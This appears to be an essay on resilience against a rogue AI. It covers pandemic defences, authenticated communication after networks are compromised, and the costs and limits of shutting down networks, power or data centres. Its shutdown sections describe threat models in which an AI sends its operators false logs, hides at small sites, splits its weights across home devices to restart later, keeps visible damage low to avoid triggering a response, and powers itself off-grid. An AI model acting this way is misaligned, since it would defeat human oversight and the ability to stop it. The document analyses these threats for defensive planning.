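According to a 2022 estimate, monitoring all 328 US ports of entry by sequencing would cost less than $1 billion a year, and a basic global network at major airports might cost as little as tens of millions. It is harder to estimate how many people must be infected before the system detects a pathogen, because that depends on how much of it they shed and how much sequencing the operators pay for. Detecting a pathogen that is a tenth as common takes roughly ten times as much sequencing.

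Suppose an attacker infects 100 people in a city of 10 million and the number infected doubles every three days. A system that can detect the pathogen once one person in 100 is infected gives the first signal after 30 days, and one that can detect it at one in 1,000 gives it after 20. If the laboratory needs a week to process a sample, the number infected grows fivefold before anyone sees the result. Getting results in hours would be nearly as useful as making the system five times as sensitive.

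Early warning then has to lead to action. Ordinary colds also spread exponentially every autumn, so scientists would have to decide which signals matter. Gopal and colleagues propose a standing group of trusted scientists and doctors who could assess a signal within days. Governments might still hesitate to order costly precautions when nobody is in hospital. An attacker could exploit that hesitation by feeding false sequences into the network until officials stopped trusting it. Laboratories that keep physical samples can check an alarm by resequencing the samples on another machine.

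### Testing the 18-fold estimate

Buterin, in *My response to AI 2027*, estimates that measures like these could cut the reproduction number (R) of an airborne disease by 10 to 20 times. Cleaner air would cut transmission fourfold, instant testing threefold because people would know to isolate, and stronger immune defences in the nose and lungs 1.5-fold, for a combined factor of 18. That would reduce an R of 15, which is typical of measles, to 0.83, and the disease would die out.

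That result requires the measures to reach every place where people infect each other. If a measure that cuts transmission by a factor of *k* reaches only a share *c* of it, the part that remains is

1 − *c* + *c* / *k*

If each measure reaches half of transmission, the factors shrink from 4, 3 and 1.5 to 1.6, 1.5 and 1.2. Their product is only 2.9, so an R of 15 falls to about 5.

| Share of transmission that each measure reaches | R starting at 3 | R starting at 6 | R starting at 15 |
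|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 2.1 | 5.2 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Coverage of 50% is almost enough to stop a disease that spreads like early COVID-19, while stopping measles would take about 97%. The table is also optimistic because it assumes that gaps in one measure are unrelated to gaps in the others. If all three measures reach only the same half of transmission, together they cut it just 1.9-fold and R stays near 8. This could easily happen, since a rich city might install all three and a poor one none.

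Homes are another shared gap. Suppose an infected person would infect three people at home and 12 elsewhere, and the measures reduce only the 12, by the full factor of 18. Each person then infects 0.67 people outside the home, but all four members of the household are infected, so together they infect 2.7 people in other households and the outbreak keeps growing. Filters and lamps would have to work at home as well, or infected people would have to live elsewhere temporarily.

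The individual factors are uncertain too. A fourfold reduction in R from cleaner air is plausible given the laboratory results, but the Australian trial measured a factor of 1.1. If cleaner air achieved no more than that, full use of all three measures would reduce an R of 15 only to about 3. A threefold reduction from testing requires tests that detect an infection before the person becomes very contagious. Esvelt doubts that even the best testing and contact tracing could keep up with influenza, which people often pass on about two and a half days after catching it. Buterin offers the factor of 1.5 for the immune system as an illustration, without citing a trial.

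In reply to doubts about coverage, Buterin says he expects that in the *AI 2027* scenario the second-strongest AI could install sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings by 2030. He also considers his figures well short of what is physically possible. This is a reasonable response to that scenario, but it is of little help to a country attacked before its own factories have sped up. Such a country could more realistically expect a two- or threefold reduction, which would be very valuable against a moderately contagious disease but would gain only about a week against the worst.

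### Diseases that get round these defences

A long silent incubation removes the benefit of ordinary testing. Gopal and colleagues call this a "Stealth" pandemic, in which an infection with few early symptoms spreads around the world and causes serious illness years later. People who don't know that a disease exists won't isolate or wear masks. Ventilation and lamps keep working, but without the threefold cut from testing, Buterin's total reduction falls from 18-fold to 6-fold. Sequencing is most valuable here because detecting the pathogen in the first few months could leave years to find a treatment.

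Gopal and colleagues expect a substantial part of the population to dismiss warnings about an illness nobody can see. Even passive measures need some cooperation, and in the Danish care homes the researchers found a few of the lamps unplugged.

Diseases can spread by touch, water, food, insects, blood or sex as well as through the air. Milner, Memic and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of a far ultraviolet-C light technology for decontamination of surfaces*, found that two to four hours of far-UVC reduced contamination in care-home rooms while the residents were out, which could help against germs that spread by touch. Far-UVC would do nothing about contaminated water or mosquitoes, which need older measures such as chlorine and bed nets.

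Mirror bacteria would be a different kind of threat. The molecules of life come in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves, and all known organisms use the same forms. Mirror bacteria would be built from the opposite ones. Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned about them in *Science* in December 2024. Nobody has made any, and the scientists thought that doing so was at least a decade away. But immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not respond to mirror bacteria. Viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack them either. The group recommended that nobody create them.

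Filters should still trap mirror bacteria, and ultraviolet light should still damage them, because neither method depends on the handedness of molecules. But mirror bacteria might live in soil and water and infect people, animals and plants from there, so reducing the reproduction number between people below 1 would not end the danger. Survivors might need to filter their air, water and food indefinitely.

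Buterin says that his argument does not cover mirror life, but adds that mirror life could not bring the sudden, clean victory that *AI 2027* describes. He is probably right about the speed. But resilience requires that attacks be recoverable, and even a slow disaster would fail that test if nobody could reverse it, so defence against mirror life has to rely almost entirely on prevention.

Measures that protect people also don't stop crop diseases, because spores travel on wind, insects and farm machinery. The best protection is to grow several unrelated varieties and species, so that one disease can't ruin them all, and to inspect fields often enough to catch outbreaks early. Food reserves then cover the loss until farmers can plant something resistant. An attacker that planned human and crop outbreaks together could make people choose between isolating and going out to bring in a poor harvest.

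### What a threat of disease is still worth

Disease suits an AI attacker better than most weapons because it leaves computers and power lines intact. But the AI would need many of the people it infected until robots could do their work. The defences affect three possible outcomes differently.

| Outcome | Defences that matter most | Extra steps for the attacker | Threats that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
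| Extinction | Early detection, filtered shelters, isolated populations | Infect nearly everyone before the alarm, then find the rest | Organisms that persist outdoors, and killing by other means |
| Collapse | Respirators and clean air for essential workers | Defeat the equipment, or convince workers that it doesn't work | Blackouts and crop disease at the same time |
| Severe loss of life | Lamps, ventilation, tests and masks for everyone, then vaccines | Use a more contagious disease or release it more widely | Infection at home and in places without the equipment |

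Extinction is the easiest outcome to prevent, since it requires almost everyone to become infected and die. Preventing collapse takes more preparation, but only a limited number of people and buildings need protection. Preventing severe loss of life requires protecting nearly everyone, and no country has that coverage.

Protecting essential workers can still weaken extortion. An attacker might threaten a pandemic that would do 100 in harm on the earlier scale, 40 from the disease itself and 60 from the hunger and disorder that follow when essential services stop. Handing over control of the government would do 80. If respirators keep essential services running, the pandemic's harm falls to 40, and people should refuse even if they are certain that the attacker will carry out its threat. They would suffer terribly, but less than if they gave in. If the disease itself did 90 in harm, protecting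 essential workers alone would not be enough.

An attacker might also offer a treatment in exchange for obedience. People who can avoid infection have less reason to accept, although those already ill may be desperate to. If the attacker then threatens a second, unrelated pathogen, the vaccine against the first will probably be useless, but the lamps, filters and respirators will work as well as before if people have replaced the worn-out parts.

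## Communication and identity checks after networks are compromised

Spare transformers, grain stores and early warnings of a pandemic help only if the people in charge can reach each other and believe what they hear. A capable attacker might be reading their email, altering their messages or phoning them in a colleague's voice. Responders therefore need channels with three properties: availability (messages get through), secrecy (only the intended people can read them) and authenticity (messages come from the apparent sender and nobody has changed them).

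Secrecy and authenticity are separate properties of a channel. An amateur radio call isn't secret even when the caller is genuine, because anyone can listen. An encrypted chat with an impostor is secret but not authentic. FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026) describes thousands of messaging accounts, mainly on the app Signal, that intruders took over without breaking the encryption. They posed as Signal's support staff and asked users for their codes, or tricked users into linking an intruder's device to their account.

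In most emergencies, authenticity matters more than secrecy. Overhearing where a repair crew is going helps an attacker, but being able to give the crew orders lets it control the repair. Secrecy matters most when people are planning to find and disconnect the attacker's own machines, because an attacker that can't read their plan has to prepare for several possible ones.

### Maersk's sheet of paper

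In June 2017 the destructive program NotPetya hit the Danish shipping company Maersk. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Lessons From Maersk’s Former CISO* (2025) covers a conference talk about the attack by Adam Banks, Maersk's security chief at the time. Only eight of the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office still worked. The office phones also failed because they ran over the same network. Maersk also lost Active Directory, the Microsoft system that records who the staff are and what each may open.

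When Maersk's network was compromised in 2017, Banks had his assistant write phone numbers on a sheet of A4 and sent analysts to a café to find out what was happening. WhatsApp groups became a vital channel, according to Zeus News' *Serendipity intervened to rescue world's largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*. One copy of the directory survived by chance, because a power cut in Lagos had taken its server offline. The local administrator removed the drive, and the company jet collected both the administrator and the drive, which Banks thinks saved up to four weeks. BTW Media's *The day global shipping lost its digital memory* places the server in Ghana instead, based on a journalist's reconstruction.

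The improvised channels worked partly because NotPetya only destroyed things. Nobody joined the WhatsApp groups pretending to be a Maersk engineer, and the surviving directory was trustworthy because NotPetya wasn't designed to secretly add accounts to it beforehand. A misaligned attacker could do both, so people need to choose their fallback channels and check who is on them before an attack.

In 2026, CISA and partner agencies recommended that organisations set up backup ways to communicate during outages, such as phone trees, radios and separate messaging services. Their guidance also recommended testing these methods regularly and rehearsing plans in simulated incidents. SecureWorld's *CISA, Partners Issue Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Crisis Comms* notes that the usual methods may not work because a company's website, email, support portal and staff login can all depend on the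 system that has just failed.

### Channels and what they share

Out-of-band communication uses a channel that does not depend on the network under attack. The figures in the table are rough and vary a lot with terrain, weather and equipment.

| Channel | Reach | What it can carry | What it may share with the compromised network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second phones and accounts | Wherever there is coverage | Calls, documents, video | Carrier, masts, cables, login provider |
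| Satellite phones and terminals | Almost anywhere with a clear view of the sky | Speech on phones, video on larger terminals | The operator's ground stations and software |
| High-frequency (shortwave) radio | Hundreds to thousands of kilometres | Speech, or a page of text in 10 to 80 seconds | Little except electricity |
| Handheld and local amateur radio | A few kilometres, or tens through a relay on a hill | Speech | The relay and its power supply |
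| Mesh radio, in which small devices pass messages along | A few kilometres per hop | Short texts | The phones people type on, and the devices' software |
| Couriers and meetings | As far as fuel allows | Anything that fits on a drive | Roads, and phones that reveal where people are |

High-frequency radio needs no masts or cables between stations, because the upper atmosphere bends the signal back to the ground. How well this works depends on the time of day and on solar activity. A page of 3,000 characters is 24,000 bits, which takes 10 seconds to send at 2,400 bits per second and 80 seconds at 300. Most countries forbid amateur operators to encrypt messages, so amateurs there can't carry secret plans, but they can send a readable message with a code that proves who wrote it.

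Couriers can carry a lot of data, but replies are slow. A driver who takes a one-terabyte drive to a site two hours away moves data at an average of 1.1 billion bits per second, but sending a question and getting the answer back by courier takes four hours. Maersk wanted to send its rebuilt software to its offices on USB sticks, but shops didn't stock enough of them. It sent the files over the networks of Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte instead, and staff copied them onto sticks at those companies' local offices.

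A second phone is the cheapest fallback, but also the most likely to fail along with the first. In July 2022 a faulty network change at the Canadian carrier Rogers cut off more than 12 million customers, and Rogers' own engineers struggled to reach each other because they used the same network. An attacker may already be inside the carrier, since SecurityWeek reports that CISA believes adversaries have embedded themselves in telecommunications networks. Satellite links avoid the local carrier but can also be attacked. As Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on Viasat's satellite network through its ground-based management system. ExecutiveGov notes that CISA and the FBI have a joint advisory on threats to such networks.

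Some national fallback systems depend on ordinary carriers. The US Government Emergency Telecommunications Service gives officials' calls priority on commercial phone networks, which helps when the lines are busy but not when an attacker controls them. SHARES, a CISA programme in which public bodies and companies pass emergency messages over each other's shortwave stations, depends less on these networks. Many European police and ambulance services have radio networks with their own masts. Britain plans to replace its network with a service that runs over the mobile operator EE. The new service will carry more data but make the emergency services more dependent on a commercial carrier.

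### Impostors among the responders

Human criminals already target companies' responses to break-ins. FBI and CISA's *Scattered Spider* (2023, updated July 2025) describes a group that steals data from large companies and extorts them. Its members search a victim's Slack, Teams and email for discussion of the break-in, and they frequently join calls where staff plan how to remove them. They sometimes create new employee accounts and support them with fake social media profiles.

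The group often gets in through the IT help desk. Its callers first ask how a password reset works, then call again to collect the details the help desk requires about a particular employee. In the last call, they pose as that employee and ask for a new password, or for the login codes to go to another phone. An AI could make thousands of these calls at once, imitating each employee's voice.

Criminals can also fake faces convincingly. In January 2024 a finance worker in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup joined a video call with apparent senior managers and then made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, about US$26 million. Everyone else on the call was fake, and the criminals had taken the voices and images from public videos, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024). Dezeen reports that the worker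 was suspicious at first but was reassured when he saw several people he recognised. He discovered the fraud only when he contacted headquarters.

In the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025), Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, said the criminals who targeted the company had not compromised any of its systems. Out of curiosity, he later used free software to make a live deepfake of himself. It took about 45 minutes and wasn't very convincing.

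Impostors have posed as people whose orders would matter in an emergency. CyberScoop reports that the FBI traced impersonation of White House, Cabinet and Congressional figures back to 2023, and that some of it used cloned voices. The impostors start with a text message and move the conversation to an encrypted app. According to the National Law Review, they may then ask for a code that copies the victim's contact list to their device, or for an introduction to someone the victim knows. Contacts gained this way make the next approach more believable.

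It is hard to say how often attackers use AI to impersonate people in calls. ITPro's *Deepfake voice calls are taking off, here's what to do* cites a Gartner survey in which 41% of corporate security chiefs reported attempts to deceive employees by phone in the past year and 36% by video call, but those figures don't show how many attempts involved AI. The article also repeats a claim from McAfee, which sells security software, that three seconds of audio are enough for an 85% voice match. *When your voice is no longer proof* (Seth, 2026) notes that India recorded 2.8 million cyber-fraud complaints in 2025 but has no separate national figure for voice cloning.

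In July 2026, the FBI still advised people to look for distorted hands, odd shadows and delays in the voice, while conceding that AI-generated content is often difficult to identify. This advice will become less useful as fakes improve, but identity checks that don't rely on a face or voice will remain useful.

### Proving who is speaking

The simplest way to check a caller's identity is to hang up and call back on a number you already had. An Interpol campaign covered in Cyprus Mail's *Police warn of AI deepfake scams as relatives, friends impersonated* (2026) centers on this advice, which would probably have prevented Arup's loss. Calling back fails if the attacker controls the phone exchange or has persuaded the carrier to move the number to the attacker's SIM card, as Scattered Spider does. The callback should therefore go through a different carrier, to a number kept on paper.

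A code word needs no equipment, and the FBI (2025) suggests that families agree on one. Biometric Update's *AI impersonation attacks against US officials growing more sophisticated, FBI warns* reports that some officials recommend the same for teams. But anyone who hears the word can reuse it, so if an attacker may be tapping the line, the word can be trusted for only one call.

Challenge and response avoids this problem because the right answer changes every time. Suppose two agencies have met and loaded the same secret key into two small devices called hardware tokens. A power station then receives an order to disconnect line 12.

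1. The station sends back a random number that it has never used before.
2. The sender's token combines K, the random number and the text of the order into a six-digit code.
3. The station's token does the same calculation and compares the two codes.

An attacker that recorded yesterday's code can't reuse it, because today's random number is different. Changing "line 12" to "line 13" in the order also changes the code, and a blind guess works one time in a million. The code has to be calculated from the order's text as well as the random number. Otherwise an attacker in the middle could pass the station's number to the real official, collect a correct code and attach it to its own order.

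Printed codes can do much of the identity checking if the tokens fail. Each side holds the same sheet of 500 numbered four-digit codes. One person asks for entry 212, the other reads it out, and both cross it off. A guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. But the codes don't authenticate what people say afterwards, so an attacker that controls the line could let the check go through and then take over the call in a cloned voice. Separate codes for the most dangerous orders, such as "disconnect" and "reconnect", reduce that risk.

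Secret keys shared between pairs of agencies become hard to manage as the number of agencies grows. Fifty agencies would need 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 shared keys, but only 50 key pairs if they used public-key signatures. Each agency signs its messages with a private key that it never gives out, and everyone else checks the signatures with a matching public key that can't produce them. The agencies still have to meet once, because an attacker could swap public keys sent by email. At the meeting, each representative reads out a short fingerprint of the agency's public key, and the others check it against a printed list.

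A hardware token protects the private key from malicious software on a laptop because the key never leaves the token. The software could still show the user a harmless message while sending the token a different one to sign. Tokens with their own screens let people see what they are signing.

For the most serious orders, organisations can require approval from two people. If an impostor fools any one official 30% of the time, two officials who decide independently are both fooled 9% of the time. If they are on the same call and each is reassured by the other's agreement, a correlation of 0.8 between their errors would raise that to about 26%. In the Arup case, the apparent agreement of other people made the request convincing. The second person should therefore receive the request over a separate channel and decide before hearing the first person's view.

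### Two agencies start again

Suppose a national grid operator and the government's cyber response centre lose their phones and staff directories on the same morning. Each has a sealed envelope in a safe, containing a code sheet, a radio schedule and a list of three meeting places.

1. Both duty officers treat every old account, phone number and email as hostile, including messages that seem to come from their own directors.
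2. At the scheduled time they make contact by shortwave radio. Each asks the other for an entry from the code sheet. The attacker can hear them, so they say only "place two, 14:00".
3. Two people from each agency attend, at least one of whom the other side has met before. They leave their usual phones behind. They compare the fingerprints of new keys, made on laptops that have never been online, and swap fresh code sheets.
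4. Each agency rebuilds its staff list in person. Two colleagues have to vouch for each employee before that person gets a new token. At six minutes each, two desks can enrol 200 essential staff in ten hours.
5. The agencies start a shared log in which every entry has a number, a time, a signature and a label, "confirmed" or "unconfirmed". At each contact they compare the latest number and a fingerprint of the whole log, so a missing or altered entry shows up.

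Restoring the old directory from a backup, as Maersk did, would be quicker, but an adaptive attacker might have altered the backup months earlier. Scattered Spider has added its own login provider to victims' systems, which let it sign in as any employee even after password changes. The old directory can still serve as a list of names, as long as nobody trusts the access rights it contains.

This plan restores a small trusted group within a day, but enrolling 20,000 employees would take 100 hours even with 20 desks. Most people in a large organisation would therefore have to take instructions from local managers they know.

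### How the checks fail

Many failures would happen because staff had lost the envelope, changed jobs or never opened it. If one officer at each agency has an 80% chance of using the code sheet correctly, first contact succeeds 64% of the time. If each agency has three trained officers and needs only one of them to succeed, that rises to 98%. But more copies give an attacker more chances to steal the codes. If the attacker has a 2% chance of having photographed each copy, the chance that they have seen the codes is 4% with two copies and 11% with six. Tamper-evident envelopes and yearly replacement reduce this risk, and yearly drills make mistakes less likely. A good drill would include a call in the director's cloned voice, which, judging by Greig's experiment, would not cost much to prepare.

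Lost tokens are a bigger weakness than lost envelopes, because organisations have to replace them quickly. An attacker can get a token by phone if the help desk will issue one to any caller who sounds upset and knows an employee's birthday. Replacement has to be as strict as enrolment, with colleagues vouching in person.

A device that has been tampered with can defeat every check that runs on it. For example, software hidden in a phone can read messages before the phone encrypts them. A fallback device can be worse than the one it replaces if the attacker knew people would switch to it. In September 2024, thousands of pagers exploded in Lebanon and Syria. Hezbollah had given them to its members to avoid phone surveillance, and Israel had hidden explosives in them before delivery. Buying several makes of radio from ordinary shop stock, years ahead, makes this kind of tampering harder. Checking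 identity with paper code sheets also helps, because a compromised radio can then leak what people say without also letting the attacker impersonate them.

Identity checks can't catch a false order from a genuine official. In January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistook a drill for a real attack and warned the whole state that a missile was coming. The alert was technically authentic, and the correction took 38 minutes. An attacker could get the same result by feeding false sensor readings to an honest official. Irreversible orders therefore need approval from a second official who has looked at different evidence. Identity checks also don't protect people from an AI that openly says it is an AI and persuades them anyway.

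### Millions of people without keys

Procedures that work for 200 responders don't work for the public. If 1% of a country of 10 million people called a hotline in the same hour to ask whether an announcement was real, and each call took three minutes, the hotline would need 5,000 operators.

Fraudsters already impersonate senior officials. A fake prime minister of Singapore joined a Zoom call and helped take US$3.8 million from one person (Beltran, 2026, *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise?*). Fraudsters have also impersonated the heads of at least five central banks. After a fake video showed the governor of Malaysia's central bank in a fight on a television set, he denied it in a video of his own, and viewers had to decide which one to believe (The Rakyat Post, 2026, *Bank Negara Flags Deepfakes Impersonating Its Governor*).

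Citizens need only the government's public key to check an announcement. Phone makers could build that key into every handset so that the phone checks official alerts automatically. This would stop forgeries unless the attacker controls the phone, because the attacker could then make it mark a forged alert as genuine. Digital identity wallets would also let citizens prove who they are to officials, but Biometric Update reports that the European Commission doubts every EU country will launch them on schedule.

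CISA and its partners advise companies to publish updates in one place and to timestamp them even when there is nothing new. When updates are regular, a missing one helps the public notice that something is wrong. But if the website is the only official source, an attacker who can take it over needs no other target. A government could read the same numbered bulletin on several radio stations, post it outside police stations and print it in newspapers, so that people can compare versions.

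Physical presence is still the strongest check most people have. ETV Bharat's *Nashik Woman Targeted In Deepfake Video Call Scam* (2026) describes a hospital worker in Nashik, India, who received a video call in November 2026 in which a deepfake with her daughter's face and voice asked for money for tuition fees. She did not believe it because her daughter was at home with her. In a crisis, a familiar nurse or police officer at the door could confirm instructions that nobody would trust on a screen. Checking in person is slow, and it works best where people already know their local officials.

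### What trusted communication takes from the attacker

Radios and code sheets limit the extra harm that confusion causes, and that harm can decide whether extortion works. In the earlier blackout example, running islands for two weeks cuts the harm to 64, below the 80 from handing over the government, so people should refuse the demand. If forged orders and lost contact delay the repair crews by one week, the harm rises to 81, and the attacker gets what it wants even though the islands worked as planned.

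Reliable reports also make bluffing harder. If people can't tell real news from fake news, an attacker who has done no damage can persuade them that it has destroyed one city and will destroy another. If officials can check with someone they trust at the scene, the attacker has to do real damage to be believed, which takes more capability and reveals more about its methods.

The attacker's extra steps are mostly physical. It has to steal a code sheet, plant a device or deceive two people separately, instead of just stealing a password. Suppose one step in the earlier three-step attack is keeping officials from organising a response. If prepared channels cut that step's chance of success from 90% to 40%, the whole attack's chance falls from 73% to 32%. That would deter an AI with something to lose, but not one that expects to be replaced. A wrong code also raises an alarm, so the attacker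 can't keep guessing unnoticed.

Secure channels and identity checks don't directly reduce threats that need no deception. An attacker with transmitters near its targets can still jam communications, and an attacker can still kill the few people who hold the keys. But most of the other resilience measures depend on coordination. Separate grid islands can't safely join until their operators have agreed on the timing, and a laboratory that finds a new virus in wastewater has to convince a health minister that the report is real. If they can't do this over a channel the attacker doesn't control, the attacker can turn the stockpiles, workshops and repair crews against the people they are supposed to protect.

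## Shutting down networks and data centres to stop a rogue AI

Once officials have a channel the attacker doesn't control, they can use it to order an emergency shutdown, switching off networks, data centres or power to stop an AI that is out of control. People depend on the same networks and power stations, so a shutdown harms them too. A government whose hospitals would fail within two days can't credibly threaten a two-week blackout, and a capable attacker would know that. Grid islands, food stores and paper code sheets therefore also determine how much defenders can switch off without causing unacceptable harm.

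### Three classes of response

Gruetzemacher ranks the five things an AI depends on, roughly by how much people would suffer from losing them, from data centres (least) to power (most). He sorts responses into three classes.

- Class 0 affects one site at most. Staff might isolate the system, close a single data centre or set another AI against it.
- Class 1 restricts infrastructure more widely. Governments close many data centres, cut networks and disable robots.
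- Class 2 shuts down power and factories across whole regions or countries.

Gruetzemacher recommends different shutdown procedures for accidents and attacks. If AI systems interact too fast for anyone to follow but none is attacking, he favours automatic circuit-breakers that reset quickly, like the trading halts stock exchanges use when prices crash. Against a misaligned AI that attacks, he wants officials to escalate step by step and hold each step until they have verified that the threat is gone.

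His rule for choosing a class is that the AI's expected damage should be at least about as large as the damage the response would do. He gives no figures, so the ones in this example are invented. A rogue AI has spread through the data centres of a country of 50 million people. Officials think there is a 60% chance that it is preparing an attack that would kill 200,000, so they expect 120,000 deaths on average if they do nothing.

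| Response | Deaths it causes | Chance it stops the attack | Total expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0% | 120,000 |
| Class 0: close one data centre | Almost none | 10% | 108,000 |
| Class 1: cut networks for a week | 2,000 | 60% | 50,000 |
| Class 2: cut power for two weeks, unprepared country | 300,000 | 90% | 312,000 |
| Class 2: cut power for two weeks, prepared country | 30,000 | 90% | 42,000 |

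By the rule, cutting the power is justified only in the prepared country. But the rule compares each response with doing nothing, and officials could choose a milder response instead. Moving from class 1 to class 2 raises the chance of success by 30 points, so it makes sense when

0.3 × expected deaths without a response > extra deaths from class 2.

In the prepared country, cutting the power causes 28,000 extra deaths, so it is justified only if the AI's expected death toll exceeds about 93,000. In the unprepared country, the threshold is about 990,000. A 1% chance that the AI would kill all 50 million people amounts to 500,000 expected deaths, so the prepared country should cut the power and the unprepared one should not.

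A rogue AI that understands the shutdown rule will keep its visible damage low. It is easiest to stop soon after it escapes, when it has done little and officials have the least evidence. Officials therefore have to judge what it could do next, and they may disagree about this while it spreads.

### What shutdowns cost

No one has shut down a country's networks to stop an AI. The nearest evidence comes from political shutdowns, accidents and companies that disconnected themselves during an attack.

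Egypt's government cut off the internet for five days in 2011, and the OECD estimated the direct loss at $90 million or more. Deloitte estimated in 2016 that a highly connected country would lose about $24 million a day for every 10 million people, or roughly 2% of its output. At that rate, Spain would lose about $116 million in a day without the internet. Spain's main employers' association estimated that the 2025 Iberian blackout, which lasted less than a day, cost the country about €1.6 billion, some 15 times as much. The methods differ, but the gap fits Gruetzemacher's view that his classes are roughly an order of magnitude apart. Both figures are for short interruptions, and losses would probably grow faster in longer ones as stocks ran out.

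Ireland's health service switched off all its computer systems in May 2021 to contain ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the owner pays. Hospitals went back to paper and cancelled many appointments. The criminals handed over a key to the files within a week, but full recovery took about four months.

Shutdowns can also disrupt payments and food deliveries. When the Canadian carrier Rogers had a network outage in 2022, the country's main debit card system failed too, and many customers needed cash. In June 2025 the American food wholesaler United Natural Foods took its own systems offline after an intrusion. Some shops had empty shelves within days, and the company expected to lose $350 million to $400 million in sales.

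A class 1 shutdown could cause all of these failures at once. Cheap preparations would help, such as keeping enough cash in circulation and printing patients' medication lists. Wholesalers could also have standing orders to keep sending each shop the same lorryload as the week before.

### Three ways to act worldwide

The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a rogue AI had already spread around the world.

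One of Vermeer's three options is to fight a rogue AI with other AI. A program he calls "digital vermin" would copy itself onto the same computers as the rogue AI and use up their processing power. A hunter AI would search computers for the rogue system and delete it. The hunter could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power. But the hunter might need as much independence as the rogue AI, and people could lose control of it too. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than his other two options, but calls them highly speculative.

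Shutting down the internet would stop the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies, at least in theory. Vermeer describes three methods:

- The largest network companies could stop announcing the routes that data should take. Most of them are probably outside the United States, and a clever AI might set up routes of its own.
- The 12 organisations that run the internet's root address directory could switch it off. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, so this is easier to arrange. Most lookups by name would fail after about a day, but an AI can use numerical addresses and doesn't need names.
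- Crews could disconnect the exchanges where networks meet and the undersea cables between continents. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But there are more than 1,000 exchanges and 600 active or planned cables, besides private links and satellites, so Vermeer considers a complete disconnection infeasible.

All three measures would disrupt banking, public safety and industrial control systems, and none would delete the AI. People would have to search for the remaining copies without using the internet.

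The last option is to explode nuclear weapons above the atmosphere, each creating a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse that induces high voltages in wires on the ground, up to 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long. Buildings weaken the pulse. Windowless metal cladding cuts the field tenfold, and large data centres may be fairly well shielded. Power lines are more exposed because long wires pick up more of the energy, so the pulse might damage the grid but leave many of the computers working. Each explosion would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres at high strength, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and respond in kind.

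Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be viable at all, and that no existing tool is likely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide. He recommends agreeing on plans with other countries in advance and, above all, preventing the situation. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a group of data centres, which he thinks would be better whenever people know where the AI is running.

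### Cutting off one site

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) found that neither federal nor state authorities in the US could swiftly and lawfully cut the power to a data centre running an escaped AI. If the companies involved refused to act, the realistic route would be a court order. On-site backup power also kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection.

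The paper focuses on a moderately dangerous AI running on identifiable machines, because governments might disregard legal obstacles in a national emergency. In its main example, a mid-sized company adapts a licensed model for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented computers. The agent breaks into several hundred organisations, including hospitals, while sending the company false logs. The model's original developer can't switch it off because it doesn't control those computers.

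Milder responses can all fail for the same reason. An AI that creates its own accounts, falsifies its logs and deceives its operators has defeated monitoring, disconnection and voluntary shutdown. Colgan and colleagues also point out that running a model takes far less computing than training it, so an escaped copy could be at any of many small, inconspicuous sites. If it can move before anyone obtains an order to cut the power, the shutdown probably won't work.

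### Stopping is not ending

A shutdown pauses an AI without necessarily removing it, because computers restart with whatever is stored on them. Gruetzemacher describes an AI that splits its weights among many home devices before the shutdown and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When reports show that restrictions are easing, the program reassembles the AI, which can now learn from its failed attempt. He acknowledges that it would run very slowly on scattered devices, but it might only need to run long enough to copy itself somewhere better.

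Cleaning infected devices makes it harder for the AI to restart, but the cleaning has to be thorough. Suppose the AI needs 1,000 pieces to restart and stores one copy of one piece on each device, and a check finds nine out of ten infected devices. With ten copies of each piece, the AI would almost certainly lose every copy of some pieces. With 70 copies of each, on 70,000 devices, it would have about an even chance of keeping the full set. Criminals have controlled larger networks of hijacked devices.

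He therefore separates containment, which stops the AI from acting freely, from neutralisation, which removes it. Governments would restore services in an order that keeps the AI contained, for example by bringing back power while networks stay off. Computers would restart in a restricted safe mode for inspection. The surest method is to replace the network and computing equipment, though he doubts anyone would do this unless the damage had come close to threatening human survival.

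Replacing the world's PCs alone would take at least four years, even with factories working normally, because well over a billion are in use and manufacturers ship roughly 250 million a year. Wiping computers and reinstalling their software is much faster. Maersk reinstalled about 45,000 PCs in ten days after the NotPetya attack. However, malicious code in a machine's built-in software can survive a wipe. A country could keep sealed computers that have never been connected to a network for its power stations, hospitals and water companies, and wipe most of the rest.

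### An AI that keeps its own lights on

Shutting down the grid to stop a rogue AI works only if the AI depends on the grid more than people do. According to *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust?* (2026), a data-centre campus in Utah is getting its own gas generators with 4 gigawatts of capacity, more than the city of Austin uses. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports doubts about how reliable such sites will be. Sites that run on gas also need a steady supply of it, so people could shut them down by closing a pipeline valve.

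Solar panels don't depend on a fuel supply that could be shut off. A site that draws 1 megawatt day and night could run several hundred advanced AI chips. It would need about 5 megawatts of panels, covering some 10 hectares, and 16 megawatt-hours of batteries for the night. If robots could clean the panels and replace failed parts with stored spares, the AI could keep going for years without a factory, while people without a grid would be in serious trouble within weeks. Even if 9% of the chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, 62% would still work after five years.

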